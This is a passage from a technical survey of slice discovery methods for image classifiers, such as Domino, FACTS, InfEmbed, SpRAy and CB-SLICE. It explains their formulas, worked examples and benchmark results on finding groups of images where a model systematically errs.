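D'Eon and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces. Successive regions contained, respectively, faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. The images with the highest individual losses were a mix of blurred, dark and badly framed photographs. On an ImageNet classifier, one region contained tools of many classes, and another contained green plants, often with an animal hidden among them. Sorting by loss instead found unusual images, such as one labelled "pizza" that shows a squirrel holding a slice.

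The benefit was less clear on chest X-rays. Spotlight returned images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to spot among the individual images with the highest losses.

D'Eon and colleagues also warn that Spotlight may fail on models that have learned a spurious correlation, using Waterbirds as their example. If the embedding mostly describes the background, the waterbirds on land lie among the landbirds on land, which outnumber them 62 to 1 in the training set. The model classifies those landbirds correctly, so the region's average loss stays low. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such networks also represent the bird, so the problem may be less severe. Searching one class at a time would keep the landbirds out of the average, but it would miss slices that span classes.

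### Domino: a mixture over embedding, label and prediction

Spotlight measures errors only by their loss, which can be the same for a waterbird that the model calls a landbird and a landbird that it calls a waterbird. Domino keeps the label and the prediction as separate pieces of information. It extends the Gaussian mixture model by giving each cluster $j$, besides its weight $\pi_j$, centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$, a distribution $p_j$ over labels and a distribution $\hat p_j$ over predictions. For images with CLIP embeddings $z_i$, labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$, Domino maximises

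$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k}\pi_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\;\hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ determines how much labels and predictions count relative to content. With $\gamma=0$, the method is an ordinary mixture model that ignores errors. A large $\gamma$ favours clusters whose images all share the same label and prediction, even if they look rather different.

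Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the simpler approach of appending each image's loss to its embedding and using standard clustering often fails, probably because the other dimensions outweigh the loss. In their own method they set $\gamma$ to 10, and they advise lowering it when the slices seem incoherent and raising it when the model does not perform poorly on them.

The fitting proceeds as follows:

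1. Domino embeds the validation images with CLIP and keeps the 128 directions along which the embeddings vary most.
2. It assigns each of 25 clusters to one combination of label and prediction, such as "waterbird, predicted landbird". Each image starts almost entirely in the clusters assigned to its own combination, with a little random noise so that these clusters can drift apart.
3. It estimates the weight, centre, spread and two distributions of each cluster from the images currently in it.
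4. It recomputes the probability that each image belongs to each cluster, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the values settle. This alternation is a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation.
5. It ranks the clusters by $\sum_c|\hat p_j(c)-p_j(c)|$, the total difference between their predictions and their labels over all classes $c$, and returns the top few.

This ranking can miss clusters full of errors. If a cluster contained ten waterbirds that the model classified as landbirds and ten landbirds that it classified as waterbirds, the two distributions would be identical and the score would be zero, although every prediction was wrong. Starting from separate combinations of label and prediction makes such clusters less likely, as does a large $\gamma$.

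Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, not its internal activations. It can therefore examine a model available only as an online service, which GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot normally cannot do.

### Eight waterbirds and two values of gamma

A small example shows what $\gamma$ does. The embedding is a single number, negative for land and positive for water, and there are two equally weighted clusters, both with variance fixed at 1. All eight images show waterbirds, so the label term is the same for each and can be ignored.

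| Image | Embedding | Background | Prediction | Cluster at γ = 1 | Cluster at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | Land | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | Land | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| C | −2 | Land | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | Land | Right | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | Water | Wrong | 2 | 1 |
| F | 2 | Water | Right | 2 | 2 |
| G | 2 | Water | Right | 2 | 2 |
| H | 3 | Water | Right | 2 | 2 |

The clusters that follow the background have centres at −2 and 2. Image E is 1 away from the water centre and 3 away from the land centre, so its embedding favours the water cluster by a factor of $e^{(9-1)/2}$, or about 55. But the model misclassifies E, and it misclassifies three quarters of the images in the land cluster and only one quarter of those in the water cluster, so the prediction favours the land cluster by a factor of $3^{\gamma}$.

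With $\gamma=1$, the odds are still about 18 to 1 that E belongs with the water images. With $\gamma=10$, the prediction contributes a factor of 59,049, which outweighs the embedding, and the odds become about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the land cluster. Image D moves the other way for the same reason. The two clusters then completely separate the wrong predictions from the right ones.

Domino starts from the groups of right and wrong predictions, but in this example the results are the same. At $\gamma=1$, E and D move back within a few rounds to the clusters that match their backgrounds, while at $\gamma=10$ they stay where they are.

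At $\gamma=1$, the slice contains exactly the land images, and its accuracy of 25% is the model's true accuracy on them. At $\gamma=10$, the slice has an accuracy of 0% because it omits the one land image that the model got right, and it also includes a bird on water. A high $\gamma$ can therefore make a failure look worse and less specific to land images than it is. In 128 dimensions, where the embedding has far more influence than here, a low $\gamma$ might well yield clusters unrelated to errors.

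### Naming a slice by finding the nearest phrase

Because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, Domino can also propose a name for each slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's images to get $\bar z_{\text{slice}}$, and those of all images in the slice's most common class to get $\bar z_{\text{class}}$. It then searches a list of phrases with embeddings $t$ for the largest value of

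$$t\cdot(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}})$$

Subtracting the class average from the slice average removes what the whole class has in common. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how much an image looks like a bird and one for how much it looks like a forest. Let the class average be (0.9, 0.1) and the slice average (0.8, 0.6). Without subtraction, the phrase "a bird", at (1, 0), scores 0.8, higher than "a forest", at (0, 1), which scores 0.6. The difference between the averages is (−0.1, 0.5), so after subtraction "a forest" scores 0.5 and "a bird" scores −0.1.

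The quality of a cluster's name is limited by the list of candidate descriptions, which someone has to prepare beforehand. For CelebA, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote thirty templates, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". A language model filled in the blanks to make 100,000 phrases, and they kept the 10,000 it ranked as most plausible. For ImageNet, they filled one template, "a photo of [blank]", with the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. For X-rays, they used 159,830 texts from physicians' reports.

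Each list omits some useful descriptions. A single common word can name a forest, but not a bird partly hidden by a branch, a combination such as white cats on grass, or the absence of a chest drain. Keeping only plausible phrases removes unusual descriptions, which may be the ones that explain an error. Medical reports seldom mention image properties that physicians consider irrelevant, such as a scanner's characteristic noise. Domino also returns the highest-scoring phrase for every slice, even one with no nameable content.

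In tests with planted slices in natural images, Domino ranked the slice's true name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice, and among the top ten in 49% to 57%. These slices came from attributes and classes that already had short names, so results would probably be worse for attributes without short names.

### PlaneSpot: two map coordinates and the model's confidence

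PlaneSpot deals with the drowning-out problem by using far fewer dimensions. For all the images of one class, it compresses the classifier's embedding of each image to two numbers. The compression method, scvis, comes from biology, where researchers use it to identify cell types. Plumb and colleagues chose it because finding a small group of unusual cells resembles finding a small group of unusual images.

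PlaneSpot rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third number, the classifier's confidence $h_i$ in the correct class, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$r_i=(s_{i1},\ s_{i2},\ w\,h_i)$$

The weight $w$ has much the same role as Domino's $\gamma$. With $w=0$, the clusters depend only on position on the map, and a larger $w$ makes images with similar confidence more likely to share a cluster. Confidence can affect ordinary clustering because it is one of three coordinates rather than one of more than a hundred. PlaneSpot fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters and chooses among them using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit and penalises extra clusters.

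The method then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster of 10 images that are all misclassified scores 1 × 10 = 10. One with 30 errors among 100 images scores 0.3 × 30 = 9, and one with 80 errors among 1,000 images scores 0.08 × 80 = 6.4. Ranking by error rate alone would put any cluster of two misclassified images at the top, while ranking by number of errors alone would put the cluster of 1,000 first, although the model classifies 92% of its images correctly.

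A two-dimensional map also lets a person look for slices directly. When Plumb and colleagues inspected maps of several large datasets, they saw known failures as separate groups. Many of these groups were very small or had odd shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return. This limitation applies to Gaussian clusters in general, including those in GEORGE and Domino.

### Failure directions

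Clustering returns clusters whether or not the errors follow a pattern. Jain and colleagues instead use a classifier of errors, which provides a check on whether there is a pattern. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine on the CLIP embeddings of validation images to find the flat boundary that best separates the images the original network classified correctly from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is the failure direction, and an image's position along it measures how closely the image fits the pattern of errors.

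The check is to test the boundary on images that the support vector machine was not trained on. If the boundary predicts the network's errors on those images, the errors follow a consistent pattern. In an experiment on classifying faces as old or young, Jain and colleagues strengthened the correlation between age and gender in the training data in steps, and the accuracy of the error classifiers closely tracked it. With the correlation in place, old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images the method flagged as errors.

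Jain and colleagues also criticise Domino's way of naming slices, because the average of a group of images is only a stand-in for the pattern of failure. They score captions against the direction itself. If $r$ is the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", and $c$ that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", they compute

$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|}$$

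and find where $\hat c$ falls along the direction. Only the added detail counts, much as in Domino's subtraction of the class average.

This still requires a list of captions. In one test, Jain and colleagues removed most images of one subclass from each class's training data, for example beavers from "aquatic mammals", and the method ranked that subclass's name first for 80% of the 20 classes. However, each list contained only the class's five subclasses, so a random guess would have been right 20% of the time. Some image generators can turn a point in CLIP space into a picture, and Jain and colleagues used one to illustrate a failure direction without captions. A person then has to work out what the pictures have in common.

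A consistent failure direction does not show why a network makes errors, because different causes can produce one. For example, the method flagged old women, whom the network misclassified because it had learned to use gender, and beavers, which it misclassified because it had seen too few of them.

### Several slices at once

A single boundary also gives only one direction per class. In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe a network that classified 54.6% of aquatic mammals correctly but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. Jain and colleagues' method found a direction for dolphins and otters, which the network classified well. The opposite direction should have represented the failures, but it matched neither beavers nor whales, which have little in common except that this network often misclassifies them. Plumb and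 colleagues attribute much of the error in clustering methods to the same merging of distinct groups.

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, DIM, finds several directions in turn. It uses partial least squares, a technique for finding what two sets of measurements have in common. For the images of one class, one set is the CLIP embedding $x$, and the other is a vector $m$ describing how the model handled the image, including its loss, its scores and whether it was right. DIM looks for a direction $u$ in the first set and a direction $v$ in the second that maximise

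$$\mathbb E\big[(u^{\top}x)(v^{\top}m)\big]$$

DIM then subtracts from each set the part explained by the direction it found in that set, and repeats the search on what remains. It assigns each validation image to the direction on which the image scores highest. It then computes the model's accuracy on each of the resulting groups and reports the worst.

To generate names, DIM searches LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images with text from the web, for images that match each direction, and has ChatGPT summarise the accompanying text. This allows a much wider range of names than a list of 10,000 words. But the summary describes web images that resemble the slice, so it may mention things absent from the slice itself.

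On CIFAR-100, where each class has five known subclasses, DIM found 57.5% of the subclasses on which the model did badly. A version that chose its directions without information about the model's behaviour found 52.5%. Two of the five subclasses count as bad, so guessing would find 40%, and most of DIM's advantage over guessing therefore came from dividing up the images' content rather than from using the model's errors. The user also has to choose the number of directions, and the right number is rarely known for a real dataset.

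### Compactness as a measure of coherence

None of these methods measures coherence directly. They assume that images in the same cluster or along the same direction will have something in common. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, proposed a measure that requires no attribute labels. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP space, with $q_{ij}=1$ if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice $S$ is the average number of these links that stay inside it:

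$$\mathrm{MC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

A slice has a compactness of 3 if each of its images has three of its nearest neighbours in the slice. A long or curved slice can still score well if it contains neighbouring images, so the measure suits the odd shapes that Gaussian clusters miss. However, it favours large slices. The whole dataset gets the highest possible score because it contains every image's neighbours, so Yu and colleagues compare only slices of equal size.

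Their algorithm gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises loss and compactness together:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the importance of compactness, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ images that the slice may contain. The images with the highest weights form the slice, and the algorithm can find another after these are removed. Because the algorithm uses only the loss, it also works for tasks other than classification. For a system that detects pedestrians in driving scenes, it found a slice whose sampled images were all taken at night. For a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA, it found a slice of blond people that the classifier labelled correctly only 34% of the time, and the sampled images all showed men. The blond people with the highest individual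 losses had no obvious feature in common.

Yu and colleagues use compactness as their main measure of success, which favours an algorithm designed to maximise it. They also report that compactness mostly ranks methods in the same order as tests with known slices, which is better evidence that it captures something useful. Still, images may be close together in CLIP space without sharing an attribute that a person can name. Their chest X-ray dataset has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, so several X-rays of one patient could form a compact group without sharing any medically interesting feature.

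## Grouping errors by how the model reached them

Two images can be close in CLIP space even though a classifier gets them wrong for different reasons. It might misclassify one waterbird in a bamboo forest because of the bamboo and another because a branch hides its bill. Images that look nothing alike can also share a cause of error. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) found an ImageNet slice containing both vine snakes and analog clocks, apparently because the network confuses clock hands with snakes. They argue that the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason", which is a stricter requirement than sharing an attribute a person can name.

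Switching from CLIP to the classifier's own embedding does not necessarily solve the problem. In *AttributionScanner*, Xuan, Piazentin Ono and colleagues (2024) made a two-dimensional map of a hair-colour classifier's embedding, picked three images at random and looked at their nearest neighbours. The classifier had often used different parts of the picture for images next to each other on the map. Several methods therefore add information about how the classifier reached its answer, such as which pixels raised the score or which training images influenced it.

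### Attribution maps and the horse source tag

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the score of a class. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compute these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the model, layer by layer. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$ to its activation, then neuron $i$ receives

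$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

For example, if a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. The pixel relevances add up to the original score.

Their clustering method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes a map for every image of one class and shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid. It then links maps that are near neighbours, with $w_{ij}=1$ for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and computes the eigenvalues of

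$$L=D-W$$

where $W$ contains the links and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Groups in real data usually have a few links to each other, so one looks instead for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. Four small values and then a jump suggest four groups. (In practice the team used a normalised version of $L$.)

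They tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. Their two classifiers were a neural network and a Fisher vector model, an older kind that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The neural network had a much higher mean average precision overall (72.1% against 60.0%), but the two were almost level on horses (81.6% against 80.5%). Comparing these scores would not have revealed that the older model had a problem with the horse class.

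SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's maps for horses. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course in another. In the remaining two it was on a source tag, a copyright watermark near the bottom of images from an online collection of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and people had used the benchmark for years without noticing. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output.

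They also ran the same clustering on the horse photographs themselves and on the neural network's maps. Both times the eigenvalues indicated a single group. The tag covers few pixels, so it has little effect on how similar two photographs are, but it dominated the Fisher vector model's maps.

SpRAy does not use errors, which helps here because the model classified watermarked horses well. A method that clusters errors could at best have returned horses without a watermark, and it is hard to notice that a set of pictures all lack one. Xuan and colleagues report a similar case with a classifier that separates grey hair from other hair in CelebA. It was right on every image in several slices, but its attribution maps for those images highlighted the mouth and eyes. Attribution maps can therefore point to a spurious attribute even when the test set contains no exceptions.

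The neural network also had a problem, which the team had missed when they inspected its maps by hand. It needed square inputs, so the developers had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. SpRAy's eigenvalues for the aeroplane class suggested several distinct groups, and in one of them the relevance was on the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later extended the method to ImageNet, a set of face photographs and a set of skin lesion images, and added ways to reduce a model's use of the artefacts the method found.

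### How far to trust the maps

SpRAy split the source tag into two groups because the tag fell in different places on the grid in portrait and landscape photographs. The clustering compares where the relevance is in each map, which works well for a watermark that stays in one corner. An attribute that moves around, such as the flower next to a bee, could be scattered over many groups, and two different objects that tend to appear in the same place could be grouped together.

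Xuan and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the map with the classifier's features. Their maps come from GradCAM, a common technique that uses gradients to estimate which areas of a network's last convolutional layer raised the score. If $F_{ij}$ is the feature vector at position $(i,j)$ in that layer and $W_{ij}$ is the map's value there, scaled so that the values add up to 1, the method clusters images by

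$$F_W=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}F_{ij}$$

This vector describes what is in the highlighted area, wherever the area is. On a Waterbirds classifier with 85.7% accuracy, the maps highlighted water in some of the method's slices, land in one, and the bird in others. The birds in one of the bird-focused slices looked very alike, which may have made them easier to recognise. A yes-or-no answer to whether this classifier relies on the background would hide that variation.

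In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) use the maps more simply. They keep only the parts of each image that GradCAM highlights and pass the result to an existing slice discovery method. With Domino, precision-at-10 (the share of a slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the true slice) rose from 90% to 92% on Waterbirds and from 87% to 90% on CelebA. Those two datasets left little room for improvement, but the masks also helped little on NICO++, where they raised precision from 24% to at most 25.4%. Marani and colleagues note that the masks cannot help with attributes that have no particular location, such as the overall brightness produced by a different scanner.

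Different techniques can also produce different maps for the same network. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks that learned to play the video game Breakout, in which a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall. Relevance propagation gave the tunnel more and more weight as the networks learned to dig it. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, gave it no weight. The two techniques measure different things, so both results may be correct, but clustering the two sets of maps could easily produce different slices. The horse case is convincing because the team edited the photographs, using the maps to choose the edit, and saw the prediction change.

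### FACTS: exaggerating the correlation

An ordinary network's scores can reflect the background, the bird and memorised exceptions together, which makes the exceptions hard to isolate. *FACTS* ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice"; Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training a second, more limited network.

The second network minimises the usual loss plus a large penalty on the size of its weights $W$:

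$$\min_W\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(h_W(x),y)\big]+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

A large enough $\lambda$ prevents the network from memorising exceptions, so it learns a simple rule, which Yenamandra and colleagues expect to be the spurious one. Training weights every class equally, because otherwise the simplest rule might be to always predict the largest class.

To choose $\lambda$ without attribute labels, they look at the probability $p$ that the network gives to each training image's correct label, and pick the $\lambda$ for which $p$ varies most within a class:

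$$\lambda^*=\arg\max_\lambda\ \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{Var}\big(p\mid\text{class } c\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. Suppose a class has 95 typical images and 5 exceptions. A network that has memorised everything gives all 100 a probability near 1, so the variance is near 0. A network that relies on the background might give the typical images 0.9 and the exceptions 0.1, for a variance of 0.03. In a version of NICO++ with a 95% correlation between class and context, the variance peaked at 0.023 with $\lambda=1$, which is 10,000 times the penalty used for ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA. The ordinary network's training accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower on the exceptions than on the other images, and the exaggerated network's was 23 points lower.

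FACTS then fits a separate mixture model to each class, using the CLIP embedding $z_i$ of each validation image and the exaggerated network's full list of class scores $b_i$:

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(b_i\mid S_j)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the weight of the scores relative to the content. Domino uses only the predicted class, which is the same whether the network gets an image wrong narrowly or with great confidence.

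FACTS and Domino both had a precision-at-10 of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. NICO++ separates them because it has six classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Each class usually appears in one context, which leaves five kinds of exception per class and 30 in all. FACTS scored 0.56 to 0.62 on NICO++, depending on the strength of the correlation, and Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27. Marani and colleagues got similar results when they ran both methods (55% to 61% for FACTS, 24% for Domino). For birds, which mostly appeared on grass, FACTS returned slices of birds on water (21% accuracy) and birds at sunset (22%).

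Most of the improvement comes from the exaggerated network's scores. With the 95% correlation, clustering had a precision of 0.38 on CLIP alone, 0.58 on the scores alone, and 0.62 on both. A high precision-at-10 is weak evidence that the method finds most of a slice. When Yenamandra and colleagues retrieved as many images as each true slice contained, they recovered 34% of the slice on average, compared with 15% for Domino.

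The main drawback of FACTS is that it needs a second training run, or several, since one has to try different values of $\lambda$. It also depends on the spurious attribute being easier to learn than the real one. If the real attribute were easier, a strong penalty would presumably push the network towards learning it instead. Yenamandra and colleagues also assume that no image has more than one spurious attribute, and they tested only one network design.

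A more basic difficulty is that FACTS clusters the scores of a network that nobody intends to use. FACTS aims to find the parts of a dataset where a correlation fails, and the exaggerated network is a good tool for that. It shows that a network can learn to use grass to recognise birds, but not whether the original network does so.

### InfEmbed: clustering by influential training images

Wang and colleagues look for the reason behind an error in the training data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test image $z$ would change if one removed a training image $z'$ and trained the model again:

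$$I(z',z)=\nabla_\theta\ell(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

The two gradients describe how each image's loss changes with the model's weights $\theta$, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss at the final weights. The value is positive if the training image helped the model on the test image and negative if it hurt. They define two errors as having the same cause if each training image influences both similarly.

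Comparing errors directly would require a list with one number per training image, often over a million. $H$ is also far too large to write down for most networks, because it has a row and a column for every weight. Their method, InfEmbed, uses an approximation $H^{-1}\approx M\Lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$ that keeps only 100 directions. It gives each image the embedding

$$\mu(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

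so that the approximate influence of $z'$ on $z$ is $\mu(z')\cdot\mu(z)$. Wang and colleagues prove that test images with similar embeddings also have similar lists of influences, then cluster the embeddings with k-means.

In the simplest version, which considers only the weights of the last layer, the similarity of the gradients of two images is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;\,x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ is the classifier's embedding of an image, $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ contains the predicted probabilities. Take a waterbird that the model thinks is a landbird with probability 0.9, so that $y-p=(0.9,-0.9)$. Its first factor with a second waterbird, called a landbird with probability 0.8, is 1.44. With a landbird that the model calls a waterbird with probability 0.9, it is −1.62. With a waterbird that the model gets right with probability 0.95, it is only 0.09. Errors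 in the same direction therefore attract each other, opposite errors repel, and correct predictions hardly matter. Domino needs the setting $\gamma$ to balance content against errors, whereas here the balance follows from the formula.

When the formula uses only the last layer, two errors count as "wrong for the same reason" if they are the same kind of error on images with similar embeddings. This version therefore cannot separate a bird lost among bamboo from a bird with a hidden bill if the embedding does not. Including earlier layers may help, but it requires more computation.

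InfEmbed did better than Domino on a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted slices. For slices that came from a spurious correlation, its precision-at-10 was 0.55 compared with Domino's 0.45 on natural images, and 0.62 compared with 0.60 on medical ones. Wang and colleagues also report that its slices were more coherent for 1,219 of the models, but their measure of coherence is the quantity that InfEmbed's clustering minimises.

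The ImageNet example used a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy on 5,000 test images. When set to find slices with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy, InfEmbed found 25 slices containing 954 images in total. It also lists each slice's "opponents", the training images that most harmed the network's predictions on that slice. One slice consisted mostly of sidewinders that the network misclassified as horned vipers, and its strongest opponents were unusual pictures of horned vipers. For the slice of vine snakes and clocks, all the opponents examined contained a clock hand.

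They also tested the opponents on a known spurious attribute. A network learned to sort X-rays of hands into five age groups from training images in which every picture of the mid-puberty group had an added tag. The test images had no tag. InfEmbed's worst slice consisted of mid-puberty images, and around 80% of its opponents were training images with the tag. They got similar results when they added a stripe or a blur instead. The harm these images did is informative because training images of the right class would normally be expected to help. But every mid-puberty training image had the tag, so opponents from that class would all have it even if some other feature caused the harm. A person still has to look at the pictures and work out which feature matters, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

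InfEmbed doesn't need CLIP or attribute labels, so it can also handle data such as text. It does need the training images and the model's weights, so it can't be used on models available only as an online service. To keep the computation manageable, Wang and colleagues sometimes used only some layers and part of the training data. The resulting influences are approximations, which they did not check by removing images and retraining the networks.

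### CB-SLICE: errors in named concepts

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image using a list of concepts that people have named in advance. The concept encoder takes the image and gives each concept a probability, such as 0.8 for "lake" or 0.1 for "black bill". The label predictor then chooses the class using only these concepts. Researchers can therefore change "lake" from yes to no inside the model and see whether the predicted class changes.

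Konforti and colleagues built CB-SLICE for models of this kind. It starts by finding the concepts that matter most for the errors. For an image with concept probabilities $\hat c_i$ and predicted class probabilities $\hat y$, the expected change in the prediction from setting concept $i$ is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

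The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}$ is the prediction after setting the concept to "absent". CB-SLICE averages this score over each class's misclassified images and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

Suppose that the encoder gives "lake" a probability of 0.8 and the model calls the bird a waterbird with probability 0.7. Setting "lake" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 0.2, a divergence of 0.53. The label predictor in these experiments receives each concept as a yes or no, so setting "lake" to present changes nothing. The score is therefore the encoder's probability that the lake is absent, 0.2, times 0.53, or 0.11. If the encoder had been 99% sure of the lake, the score would have been 0.005, although removing the lake would have changed the answer just as much. The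 formula can therefore rank a concept low when the model gets it wrong confidently.

CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images with a Gaussian mixture model, using the encoder's outputs for the selected concepts before they become probabilities. Two extra terms in the objective favour slices whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. To name slice $S_j$, it applies the same kind of score to membership of the slice:

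$$\mathbb E_{v\sim\mathrm{Bern}(\hat c_i)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S_j\mid x,\hat c_i=v)\,\|\,P(S_j\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $v$ is 1 with probability $\hat c_i$ and 0 otherwise. The slice is named after the concepts with the highest averages. Changing these concepts would move images out of the cluster but might not correct the prediction.

Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary networks and on bottleneck models, whose two parts they trained either one after the other (sequential) or together (joint). Their CelebA task is to classify people as men or women, and blond men are among the known error slices. MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The table gives precision-at-10.

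| Dataset | Model | Domino | GEORGE | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary network | 0.53 | 0.34 | Not applicable |
| Waterbirds | Bottleneck, sequential | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Waterbirds | Bottleneck, joint | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Ordinary network | 0.61 | 0.55 | Not applicable |
| CelebA | Bottleneck, sequential | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| CelebA | Bottleneck, joint | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
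| MetaShift | Ordinary network | 0.75 | 0.64 | Not applicable |
| MetaShift | Bottleneck, sequential | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| MetaShift | Bottleneck, joint | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Domino's 0.53 on Waterbirds is far below the 1.0 that Yenamandra and colleagues measured. Konforti and colleagues gave their validation set the same skewed mix as the training set, which left only 44 waterbirds on land among 3,696 images. They also had Domino return 4 slices, whereas its developers used 25 clusters.

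Konforti and colleagues also measured purity, the share of each matched slice that belongs to the true group. For the joint model on Waterbirds, it was 76% for CB-SLICE and 24% for Domino. Much of that difference probably arises because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, while Domino clusters all the images. By the accuracies they report, the joint model misclassified about 38 landbirds, 30 of them on water, and about 57 waterbirds, 16 of them on land. Dividing the errors by class would give two slices that are 79% and 28% pure, or 53% on average, which is about twice Domino's figure. Clustering on concepts accounts for the rise from 53% to 76%.

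The names can be more informative than a background label. One slice contained landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds, and its name included "medium size", a concept the encoder predicted wrongly. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The models classified around 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so Konforti and colleagues conclude that the water alone does not explain the failures. In other slices, the encoder predicted every concept in the name correctly but the label predictor still chose the wrong class, usually because the combination was rare. For example, about 1.5% of the men in CelebA are blond and don't have a big nose, compared with about 22% of the women.

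CB-SLICE needs a list of concepts and labels for them, and it cannot name anything missing from the list. For Waterbirds, the team used 112 bird attributes and added the four background types themselves, so the list included the spurious attribute. For MetaShift, they used CLIP to label the concepts, which makes the method partly dependent on an outside model, something they object to in other methods.

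### What the internals establish about reliance

Of these methods, the bottleneck model gives the strongest evidence of reliance. If switching "lake" from yes to no changes the class, we know the label predictor uses that concept without having to infer it from a pattern of errors. But reliance, in the strict sense, concerns a change in the image. The encoder's "lake" output might respond partly to the kind of bird, because the two appeared together in training, and its "medium size" output might respond partly to water. If the size output does respond to water, the background is causing the errors through a concept named for the bird's size. Pasting the same landbirds onto a forest background and checking whether the encoder still outputs "medium size" for them would show whether this is happening.

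Internal evidence can also rule out an explanation that accuracy figures alone could not. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that the neural network's performance on horses varied with whether there was a hurdle in the picture, but its attribution maps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider, not the hurdle. Horses at hurdles are usually in mid-jump and facing the camera, so the pose is a more likely explanation than the hurdle itself.

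Most people who want to audit a classifier have an ordinary network, and a bottleneck model trained on the same images may fail differently. Konforti and colleagues report the accuracy of all three of their models on the known error slices:

| Error slice | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, sequential | Bottleneck, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
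| Blond men | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

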